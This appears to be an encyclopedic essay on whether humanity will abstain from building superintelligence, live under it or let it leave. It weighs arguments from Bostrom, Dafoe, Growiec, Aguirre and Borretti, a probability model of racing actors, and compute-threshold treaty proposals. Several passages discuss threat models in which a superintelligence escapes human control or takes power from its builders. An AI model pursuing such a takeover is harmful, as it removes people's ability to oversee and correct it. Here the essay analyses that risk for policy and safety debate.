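# Whether humanity could stay below a superintelligence or let it go its own way

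## The options and the argument that they are unlikely

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. This definition follows the one in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A program that beats every human chess player or proves theorems no mathematician could does not meet it if people still do better at other kinds of thinking.

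If people learn how to build a superintelligence, they will have to decide what their place beside it will be. They might decline to build it, live with it as the weaker party, or let it develop in its own way and leave. Many people expect that none of these will happen, because someone always continues development and people don't willingly return to an earlier stage.

### Self-improvement, and how far it had got

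Most accounts of how superintelligence might arrive involve recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design so that each version is better at making the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

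*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term for cases where a gain in the system increases the capacity to produce later gains. Repeating a process does not by itself create this kind of loop. An engineer who runs the same optimising program a thousand times may end up with a much better product, but the program itself has not improved.

Whether a true loop takes off depends on how much each step yields. Suppose each improvement makes possible, on average, *r* further improvements, so that one leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) and progress eventually stops. At *r* = 0.5, for example, the total is two, including the first improvement. If *r* stays at 1 or above, the total keeps growing until physical limits or a shortage of compute (the specialised chips and processing power that AI needs)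 stop it. People who doubt the explosion generally expect each step to be harder than the last, which means they expect *r* to fall.

By late 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of the work of AI research, under human direction. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 6 September, in the first instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern", while people still set the research priorities. In a November update OpenAI estimated that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps unaided, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the company warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that part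 of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The researchers who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September, credited people with all the ideas they named as central to it. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said some ideas grew out of conversation with the company's coding assistant.

Most of the evidence against a self-sustaining loop comes from other sources. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for the research group Epoch AI whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These results are early and come from a narrow test of one technique, but they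 are more relevant to the loop than a count of finished tasks, because a loop needs the system to find the next improvement as well as run the experiments. TechRadar cautions in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that more activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress, and this also applies to OpenAI's figures on research activity. Wen concludes from the published studies that some systems, in limited settings, have improved how they produce later updates, but that nobody has yet established "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

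### Staying below, letting go, merging

"Remaining below" superintelligence can mean two things. The first is abstaining, where humanity does not build superintelligence at all, or does not build it until set conditions are met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed in the United States in 2026, would impose a conditional ban, halting the work until a new federal department existed to oversee it. If humanity abstains, people remain the most capable thinkers on Earth.

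The other meaning of staying below a superintelligence is living under one, with people neither merging with it nor matching its abilities. How well they live then depends heavily on how it behaves. People can end up in this position without choosing it. A country that doesn't build a superintelligence while its rival does will live under the rival's.

Departure means that a superintelligence develops without human interference and moves its activity away from Earth. Either can happen without the other, since people may leave alone a system that stays on Earth, or keep control of one that sends probes to other planets. After a departure, the people who remain can build another superintelligence unless the know-how goes too, so they have to decide again whether to abstain.

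Many futurists instead expect people to enhance their own abilities until they keep pace with the machines, or to merge with them. The proposed means include drugs, genetic selection, brain–computer interfaces and uploading, which would copy a mind onto a computer. The biological routes look slow. Bostrom estimated that selecting the better of two embryos would gain about 4 IQ points and selecting the best of a thousand about 24, and each round would take a generation. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at some two billion cycles a second, so keeping up would probably mean moving more and more of one's thinking into hardware. But Bostrom judged that designing a brain–computer interface good enough to make a person superintelligent would be as hard as building human-level AI. If so, anyone who could build the interface could build the AI without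 it, and merging would be unlikely to come first.

### The argument in four premises

The case against both staying below and letting go can be put in four steps.

1. Someone who is able to go further will do so.
2. Nobody can withdraw what someone has developed.
3. Civilisations do not willingly go back to a less developed state.
4. Those who stay below lose influence to those who do not, so few will choose to stay.

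Therefore humanity will choose neither to remain below superintelligence nor to let one go its own way.

Premise 1 closely resembles Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless development effectively ceases. The premise counts against abstaining because it requires only that "someone" go ahead, and abstaining fails if a single capable actor defects. It is no argument against living under, since once one actor goes ahead, everyone who does not follow is living under by definition. To argue that people will refuse that position, the sceptic has to rely on premise 4.

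The reasoning behind premise 4 is clearest in the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The doctrine starts from the point at which AI systems do most AI research. Progress is then limited by the best available system rather than by human expertise, so whoever has that system improves fastest and even a small lead widens. The leader uses its lead to develop weapons and defences, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation and missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. On this reasoning, staying below superintelligence leaves an actor at the mercy of any rival that does not.

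But the chain assumes that the leader controls its own machine. Amadori and colleagues also describe an extinction doctrine, which holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose its power to shape events. On that view, the winner of the race loses influence just as the laggard does, so premise 4 gives nobody a good reason to race, though people who wrongly expect to keep control may race anyway. Their remaining category, the replacement doctrine, holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economic and political order. A country that fell behind would then lose income and standing, but it might accept that loss. So premise 4 is strong only under a particular forecast of what superintelligence can do and who controls it.

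The argument that people are unlikely to let a superintelligence go its own way rests mainly on premises 3 and 4. Its owners would have to give up the most capable system in existence, and they would fall behind any rival who kept a comparable one. The conclusion concerns only what people will choose, so a superintelligence that left without permission would not count against any of the four premises.

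### Halting, reversal and refusal

Premises 2 and 3 are about reversal, which means losing or giving up a capability people already have. No superintelligence existed in late 2026, so a decision not to build one would be a halt, in which people keep what they have but go no further. Even many examples of societies that refused to give up their tools would not show that a halt must fail. The word "relinquishment" blurs this difference because it covers deliberately giving up either a working technology, which is a reversal, or the research that leads to one, which can be a halt.

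Refusing to take part is different again, because one person, firm or country stays out while others carry on. A single village that does without cars shows that refusal is possible, but not that the world could do without them. The collapse of a treaty among rivals would count against a general halt, but each signatory could still refuse alone. Someone living under superintelligence who turns down an implant is refusing in this sense. Departure is closer to reversal, at least for the owners, so premise 3 counts against it more strongly than against any other option.

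The distinction does not fully answer the sceptic, because a late halt may require some reversal. If existing models already do part of the research that leads to their successors, and if chips keep getting cheaper, standing still may require limits on tools that people use every day. The historical record of reversal therefore matters more to abstaining if the halt comes late. An early halt has some support inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory rules.

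### Impossible, unlikely, undesirable

The claim that restraint "will never happen" can mean that people could not hold back, that they could but will not, or that they ought not to. These claims need different evidence. One genuine case of comparable restraint refutes the claim that it is impossible. Whether restraint is unlikely depends on how often it has occurred and on what the people involved stand to gain. Counting cases cannot settle whether it is desirable. Someone can also want restraint without expecting it. Polls have found large majorities in the United States and Britain opposed to developing superintelligence, and a person in one of those majorities may still expect a company to build it.

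*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers a way to distinguish such claims. It uses language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort their premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal beliefs. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but they differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The arguments come from one podcast, and the models had to infer many unspoken premises, so the proportions may not hold for the wider debate.

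Sorted in this way, the sceptical argument consists of forecasts and causal claims, and premise 3 rests on a reading of history. It contains no stated evaluation, so it cannot show that staying below would be bad. It may contain an unstated one, plausibly in premise 4. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises implicit, a higher share than for any other kind of premise. The step from "they lose influence" to "few will choose it" holds only if most people value influence above what they would keep by staying below. A community that cared little for influence could agree that it would lose influence and still choose to stay below.

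People who have taken sides hold a wider range of views than simply for or against building superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it to give its holder overwhelming power and wants the United States and its allies to get there first. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates and national security officials, signed a call for a ban on developing it. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. If he is right that such control is impossible, that counts against living under a superintelligence and in favour of abstaining from building one. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose sole purpose is to build a superintelligence that is safe by design. If it succeeds, most people would live under one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to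 merge with their machines. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 of intelligent machines that leave humans behind, and in 1994 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that people regard such machines as their "mind children". That attitude is close to succession, the view that machine minds may rightly replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer designer Jeff Hawkins doubt that a runaway explosion of intelligence will happen at all.

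## The case that humanity will neither stop nor turn back

The popular prediction that someone will build superintelligence has no conditions beyond technical feasibility. *Why We Will Not Refuse Creating Superintelligence*, a web essay, says, "If it is technically possible to create Superintelligence, it will be created." Its evidence is mostly about motive. OpenAI's charter commits the company to trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth of thought. Google DeepMind has published a similar aim, and Elon Musk founded xAI to build an AGI that would try to understand the universe. But ambition at a few companies doesn't show that nobody will stop them. More careful writers try to explain why restraint would fail even if most people wanted it.

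### Bostrom's escape clause

The most general explanation is the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

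Bostrom's condition is that the scientific and technical enterprise as a whole must cease, so a ban on superintelligence research alone would not meet it. If the rest of science went on, he expects the neglected capability to arrive anyway. Researchers may reach it by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The history of AI offers some support for this. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the main insights about training neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and if one group misses a breakthrough, another is likely to find it.

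The escape clause is therefore narrow. It covers a civilisation that gives up research altogether, or loses the ability to do it, but not one that permanently forgoes a single important technology while continuing with everything else. Bostrom acknowledges that such a civilisation would make the conjecture false. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that permanent abstaining will fail, because that would assume the conclusion. The reasoning about indirect routes and falling costs does count against abstaining, but it applies better to neglect than to prohibition. A student with a cheap computer can still work in a field that a funding agency has lost interest in, but a law against training large systems would be an obstacle.

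Some restatements of Bostrom's conjecture are stronger than the original. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, drops "effectively" from the condition that research does not effectively cease, and it covers all capabilities that physics allows, not only the important basic ones. If a world government closed all but a few harmless laboratories, research would have effectively ceased and Bostrom's conjecture would no longer apply, but the entry's version would still predict every technology that physics permits.

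Even in Bostrom's wording, the conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with a delay of a thousand years or with abstaining until set conditions are met. Bostrom also counts institutions and procedures as technology, including double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings. If humanity eventually obtains every important capability, it should also obtain reliable ways to check on rivals and enforce a ban, if these are possible. A believer in the conjecture should then expect both superintelligence and the means of preventing it, and the outcome would depend heavily on which came first.

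### Competition

The conjecture does not explain why a society that dislikes a technology would adopt it. Dafoe offered an explanation in 2015 that he called "military–economic adaptationism". Many societies are free to ignore a new technology until one of them adopts it and gains wealth or military strength. The others then come under pressure until they either adopt it too or lose their resources to those who have. An old argument against technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change, was that technology only opens a door. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that competition "forces us through" it.

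In this sequence, a technology can spread even if nobody wants it for its own sake and it doesn't make people better off. Farming spread even though the median person's health and welfare probably fell after the agricultural revolution, according to evidence Dafoe cites.

He describes several levels of selection. At the smallest scale, people can build more or less what they like. But a way of life needs resources to sustain itself and spread, so economic competition limits which ways of life last. Military competition and the natural environment limit them further.

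One objection is that wars are rare, and people make most decisions about technology, such as how to design a British housing estate, without an enemy in mind. Dafoe answers that societies anticipate competition. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its faults rather than discover them in a crash, and governments can likewise adopt what they expect a future war or market to demand. He thinks this helps to explain why scholars disagree. Those who study an invention closely see people arguing and choosing, while those who study centuries see a direction, and they can see it without knowing what causes it.

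Dafoe takes one of his examples, Britain's electricity supply, from the historian Thomas Hughes. Local power stations under local control suited British ideas of democracy, but under the pressure of war their extra cost became excessive and the country moved to a national grid. Dafoe's main example is Tokugawa Japan, which by his account gave up firearms for about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853. Both countries held out until an outside threat became serious. This is good evidence that rivals can end a society's refusal, but not much evidence about a halt that included all the rivals. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but he thinks governments still act out of fear of losing a strategic position.

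Superintelligence also differs from steamships in that it could destroy the state that builds it, if it is misaligned and pursues aims that conflict with what its makers intended, and selection rewards only the adopters that survive. If leaders recognize this danger, the same foresight that leads them to adopt useful weapons should make them hesitate. If they underestimate it, competition will push them on until the first failure, and they may not get a chance to learn from it.

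### Momentum

Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how a technology is fairly open to choice when it is young but becomes harder to change as people build it into factories, laws, careers and cities. American cities that spread out around the car, for example, cannot easily acquire a dense, walkable centre, and this would be true even if the United States had no competitors.

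Momentum mainly makes it harder to turn back. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on a superintelligence, its owners would lose a great deal by letting it leave, even if every rival agreed to it. Momentum is less of an obstacle to never building one, because nobody depends on a superintelligence yet. People do depend on the industry that might produce one, with its data centres, investors and trained staff, and they have reasons to keep it growing. But large investments don't always keep an industry on the same course. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI, notes that the efficiency gains of the Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the advantage of owning more hardware. A firm whose data centres have lost their value has less reason to stay on its current course.

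Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate how far early choices fix later ones. In his view, the costs and benefits of each technology usually mattered more, though some argue that electric cars or wind power would have succeeded much earlier with more investment. He still advises asking, before a large investment, whether it will make a different path harder to choose later.

A ban could also gather momentum once it had inspectors and courts to enforce it and firms that had arranged their business around it. Momentum is therefore a reason to decide early, but not a reason to expect a decision to build.

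### Intelligence and control

Competition and momentum can explain how people end up with a technology they don't want, but other writers start from what people do want. In 2003 Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy who served as NASA's chief historian, proposed an "Intelligence Principle" in a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He treated the improvement of knowledge and intelligence as the central force in cultural evolution, and inferred that a culture that can raise its intelligence will do so. He reasoned that if other civilisations exist and are far older than ours, most have probably moved from biological minds to artificial ones.

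The principle has some force because intelligence, unlike most things technology provides, helps with nearly every other aim. But Dick had only one technological species to generalise from. It is also unclear whether a culture raises *its own* intelligence by building a separate machine that outthinks it. Better schooling, enhancement and specialised software would all satisfy the principle, so it fits a future in which people merge with machines at least as well as one in which they build something superior to themselves.

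The economist Jakub Growiec, writing in 2026, starts from the human pursuit of control. On his account, people try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find new ways to do all of this better. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom had drawn up that list to describe what almost any advanced AI would seek, whatever its final goal, and Growiec thinks it describes people equally well. Each person pursues control locally, with limited information and reach, and the combined result is not what everyone would choose together. People with similar power can each act sensibly and all end up worse off, as when everyone takes as much as possible from a shared resource and exhausts it. When power is unequal, those at the top impose their own preferences.

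Growiec concludes from this that as soon as superintelligence is possible, one of a handful of unusual people will decide to launch it on humanity's behalf and without its consent. This person might be the head of a technology company or a leading politician, and will probably be strongly influenced by the thought that a rival would otherwise get there first. This would explain how a species of mostly cautious individuals can take enormous risks. Growiec's example is the Manhattan Project's first nuclear explosion, which went ahead although physicists had raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. But the project's physicists had calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely, so the example shows only that they accepted a small estimated risk in the middle of a war. Growiec also claims, much more broadly, that people always try out a new technology, however dangerous, but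 a single clear case of restraint would refute this.

Growiec's argument has a tension. He expects a superintelligence to take control away from people, which gives anyone who wants control an excellent reason not to build one. He resolves this by pointing to the people who will decide. In his account, they tend to overestimate their own power and may imagine that the machine would listen to them. Some hope to fix their own preferences in it as a legacy, and racing one another makes them lose sight of the wider picture. If he is right, the outcome depends on what a few people believe, and evidence or a bad accident could change their minds.

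Growiec thinks superintelligence may arrive against humanity's wishes if companies keep scaling up their systems and politicians, especially in the United States, keep declining to regulate them. He does not welcome this, and he wants development halted if the chance of a friendly superintelligence is too low to justify the risk.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, makes a similar forecast and recommends the course it predicts. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describe technology and markets as a single self-reinforcing process that nobody can stop or reverse. They appeal to thermodynamics, claiming that matter in a flow of energy tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, and that life, civilisation and AI are successive stages of this process.

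The universe's total entropy (roughly, disorder) increases whether a civilisation grows, stagnates or dies out, so the direction this gives the universe doesn't help us predict which will happen. History is better evidence. Bostrom calls the long accumulation of useful knowledge unmistakable, but warns that a trend within one period may turn out to be the rising half of a cycle. He prefers not to call this accumulation "progress", because greater capability need not make life better. Accelerationists urge people to speed the process up, but that makes sense only if its pace depends on what people do, in which case they could also slow it down.

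### How the odds grow with the number of actors

Much of the intuition behind these arguments comes from the number of actors involved. One cautious government might hold back for a long time, but it seems unlikely that every actor will. As a simple model, suppose that *n* actors can build superintelligence and that each has the same chance *p* of going ahead in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them hold back for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). Over ten years, this chance is as follows.

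| Capable actors | 0.1% a year each | 2% a year each | 5% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18% | 40% |
| 3 | 3% | 45% | 79% |
| 20 | 18% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The yearly chances are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate how fast the chance that someone builds superintelligence rises with the number of actors. At 2% a year, any one actor will probably hold back for the whole decade, but among 20 actors, at least one almost certainly won't. If the actors disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, the one who worries least is likely to make the decision. Cheaper computing increases the risk by making more actors capable of building it.

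By the same figures, twenty actors that each have a 0.1% chance of going ahead in a year are about as safe as one actor with a 2% chance. A ban would therefore have to keep the number of capable actors small, which a government could try to do by controlling access to chips, or make each actor much less likely to go ahead.

All this assumes that the actors decide independently. If all 20 instead respond to the same signal, they all go ahead or none does. With a 2% yearly chance of that signal, the chance that any of them goes ahead within ten years is 18%, the same as for a single actor. If there is instead an even chance that an agreement stops all 20 for the decade, and they otherwise decide independently at 2% a year, the ten-year chance is about 49%, half the figure without a possible agreement.

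Real governments and companies watch each other closely, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. An alarming accident might make them all more careful at once, while fear of coming second might make them all less careful. If that fear raised the yearly chance that each of three actors builds the machine from 2% to 5%, the chance that at least one builds it within ten years would rise from 45% to 79%. Actors that imitate the first builder don't change this chance, because the machine already exists by then.

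In the model, it seems inevitable that someone will eventually go ahead, however few actors there are. If three actors each have a steady 2% chance of going ahead each year, the chance that at least one does so within a century is 99.8%. But this requires the yearly chance to stay well above zero. If it halved every decade, perhaps because inspectors became better at their work, the chance that any of the three would *ever* go ahead would level off at about 70%. If it rose as computing became cheaper, near-certainty would come sooner. The claim that someone will "eventually" go ahead therefore depends on an assumption about how well institutions will keep up with the technology, which has to come from outside the model.

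### "It will happen" and "it will happen unless"

Dafoe, who supplied the competitive mechanism, told 80,000 Hours that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could deploy AI only where and as far as that was safe, even if nobody had fully solved the problem of making AI behave as intended. His mechanism applies to rivals who have no such agreement. It therefore supports the conclusion that if superintelligence is possible, someone will build it unless something coordinates the capable actors or takes away their ability to go ahead.

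That is still a strong claim if coordination is very unlikely. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rates the difficulty of enforcing an AI agreement as extreme, because the technical barriers to verification are the same however dangerous people think AI is. It describes the race as leaving everyone worse off than joint action would. The strongest version of this account assumes that the catastrophic risks outweigh even a winner's gains and that the actors take those risks into account. The paper considers the second assumption weaker. It argues that even actors who ignore the danger waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for talent, and would do better by coordinating their investment.

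An actor who expects to win the race and keep control of a superintelligence may prefer racing to stopping. Inspections help parties who want to stop but don't trust each other, and they would not persuade this actor to stop. The actor would have to change its mind about the danger, or others would have to prevent it from building one. It helps to know which kind of actor people have in mind when they call the race inevitable.

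Belief in inevitability can also affect the result. Dotson (2015) explored the social processes that lead citizens to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and the antidemocratic effects of that belief. Voters who expect a technology to arrive whatever they do have little reason to demand a say in it. A company has little reason to hold back if it is sure its rival will go ahead, and in the model this raises the yearly chance for everyone. Dafoe answers critics of determinism by arguing that people who want to shape history will waste their effort unless they have an accurate idea of where they will meet resistance. He and the critics could both be right, because calling a likely outcome inevitable makes it more likely, and people who pretend it would be easy to prevent neglect the hard work required.

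If anything, competition makes it more likely that many people will live under a superintelligence. It gives owners a reason not to let one go its own way, but only while they have rivals. An owner with no serious competitor could let its machine leave without falling behind anyone, though the owner would still lose something it had come to rely on.

### Un-inventing and leaving unbuilt

The argument that humanity cannot un-invent superintelligence is stronger when applied to the knowledge that leads to it, since nobody has invented superintelligence itself yet. Much of that knowledge is already public. Even if nobody could ever erase it, a builder would still need chips, electricity, skilled staff and either permission or secrecy, and governments can deny these things to people who have the knowledge. A world could therefore know how to build a superintelligence and not build one. Bostrom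 himself points out that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it.

The distinction between having a capability and using it fits superintelligence less well than some other technologies. A state can build a bomb and leave it in a silo for decades. But developers find out what an AI system can do largely by training and running it, and a superintelligence that is running may already be acting on its own. People who wanted to have superintelligence without using it might therefore have to stop before they knew for certain that they had it.

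Because knowledge of how to build a superintelligence lasts, each generation would have to renew the decision to abstain, possibly when building one had become much cheaper, and one failure would be enough to end it. Whether people kept abstaining would depend on how heavy the burden of abstaining became and how much they feared building one. The permanence of the knowledge doesn't determine either.

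## The case that humanity can decline to build superintelligence

### Butler, Joy and Kurzweil

The idea of stopping machines is older than the computer. In 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler traced the development of machines from the lever and the pulley and predicted that they would succeed people as rulers of the Earth. He urged his readers to destroy every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people had already become the machines' servants. *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, published by Pessimists Archive, links the letter to the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against machines in the *Dune* novels.

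In *Erewhon*, Butler's satirical novel of 1872, a country follows this advice. The Erewhonians forbid new inventions and, after a series of compromises, keep only machines that have been in use for more than 271 years. A satire can't show that this would work, but it does show that a society that acts late has to give up tools it depends on. Most modern proposals set the limit at or near the best existing technology, so they would require a halt but very little reversal.

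In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that humanity should give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. These fields worried him more than nuclear weapons because they would not need large facilities or rare materials, so knowledge alone might let a small group do enormous harm. He thought inspection would be difficult but possible, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

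Kurzweil, the inventor who expects people to merge with their machines, replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and elsewhere that relinquishment on this scale would require a totalitarian government. He argued that technology advances through many small steps, most of them harmless and useful, so a ban would have to reach into almost every laboratory. It would also deprive people of cures and push the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He accepted narrow relinquishment, though, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

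This is a strong objection to Joy's proposal because, as Joy himself explained, only very close surveillance can stop a technology that needs no large facilities. But as far as anyone knows, building superintelligence does need them. Companies train their most capable AI systems in enormous data centres, which would be hard to hide. A ban on training the largest general-purpose systems might therefore be narrow enough to meet Kurzweil's own standard, at least while training remains so expensive.

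### The argument against inevitability

In *On Inevitability*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) uses the same fact to argue against the belief that someone is bound to build superintelligence. He first argues that calling something inevitable without giving a date is little help in deciding what to do now, because almost anything will happen if you wait a million years. Everyone dies eventually, but nobody takes this as a reason to die today. He would rather people said they expect superintelligence within five or ten years and defended the number.

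He then asks how something inevitable could depend on so few people. By his count only two companies lead the field, both in the same city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move it slightly forward, and the same specialists keep changing jobs between them. This shows that few parties would have to agree to a halt, though any one of them might not be able to bring it about alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (late 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

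Borretti disputes the claim that superintelligence is worth too much money for anyone to leave it alone. He argues that people would soon lose control of the economy it created and would not receive the money. He adds that rich societies already give up valuable things out of caution, including housing and nuclear power. He exaggerates when he calls nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere, since about thirty countries run reactors, but regulation has often outweighed profit. He also rejects the claim that history is heading towards superintelligence, because the same trends could equally lead to people uploading their minds or enhancing themselves. Since these futures exclude one another, the trends can't make any one of them inevitable.

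Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that companies and governments are racing to build superintelligence because they mistakenly expect it to give them power. He expects it to take power from them. He compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern would be too slow and limited for the rule to have any effect. On this view, a government that built a superintelligence would lose its country to it, so even a government that cared only about its own power would have a reason to stop.

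The fern is only an analogy, though, and Aguirre admits that the formal results on uncontrollability are less thorough than a mathematical proof. He hopes some very different design might be provably safe.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the *Guardian* in July 2025 that human-level AI is not inevitable and that people still have the power to change course. According to its subtitle, his forthcoming book *Obsolete* will explain how to stop the industry's race "to replace us". The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, has objected that this sort of argument sets people against machines when AI is already widely used. But someone can accept that AI is widely used and still want a halt. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, told the Carnegie Council that AI is the result of deliberate human decisions. That is true, but Dafoe explains how competition can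 lead many separate decisions to produce an outcome that no single decision-maker could have prevented.

### Two conditions

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), leaves out most of this argument. It has gathered more than 71,000 signatures, and many of the signatories would agree on little else. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

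They want a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds that AI tools could still help people flourish. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, a commentary published soon afterwards, interprets the statement as forbidding steps with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. On that reading, most AI development could continue.

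This is a call to abstain until set conditions hold, so a supporter doesn't have to think that superintelligence would always be wrong. The conditions are independent. Scientists might agree that a design was safe while the public still rejected it, for example because people did not want machines to do all the important work. The text doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus, or how to stop a country that disagrees.

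### What a ban would forbid

Detailed proposals try to answer these questions. One is a complete treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Aguirre's proposal is less strict and begins with national rules.

Both would limit the computation that goes into an AI system instead of limiting its abilities. Developers can't reliably predict what a system will be able to do before they train it, so a rule about abilities might take effect only once the dangerous system existed. Computation is a rough guide to ability, but people can measure it in advance. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ per second.

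| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | no separate limit | 10²³ FLOP |
| Duty to report training above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, with approval in advance |
| Limit on running speed | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | no fixed limit |
| Oversight of chip clusters above | about 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s or their equivalent |
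| Research on better training methods | no general ban | banned if it leads towards superintelligence |

When Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025, nobody had trained a system with as much as 10²⁷ FLOP, so his limit would still have let the largest developers train bigger systems. The treaty's limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a thousand times lower and would have ruled out training some systems that already existed, such as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training compute makes a system dangerous and because training methods keep improving. Developers could keep using their old models but could not train new ones on the same scale, so the treaty would mainly halt development and reverse it slightly.

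Aguirre would limit running speed to roughly the output of 100,000 H100s, because even a system of modest ability might be dangerous if it worked much faster than people could follow. Developers could hide some of their computation by training a small model on the output of a big one, which gives the small model some of the big one's ability. He would therefore count the computation that went into both.

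Much AI development would remain legal. Under the treaty, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger projects for safe purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Aguirre would steer developers towards what he calls "Tool AI". He thinks the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, great generality and very high intelligence. He would accept a protein-folding program, which is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions, which is general but not very autonomous. Companies that built a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault, and their executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence.

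Aguirre concedes that the boundary is hard to maintain, because greatly increasing one of these properties tends to increase the others. Many people would also want to turn a capable chatbot into an independent agent. He therefore relies on the limit on computation as a backstop.

### Why chips make a ban enforceable

A ban on software alone would be almost impossible to enforce, because people can copy a program for free and send it anywhere. Chips would be easier to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need. China has begun to develop its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think inspectors could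 track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

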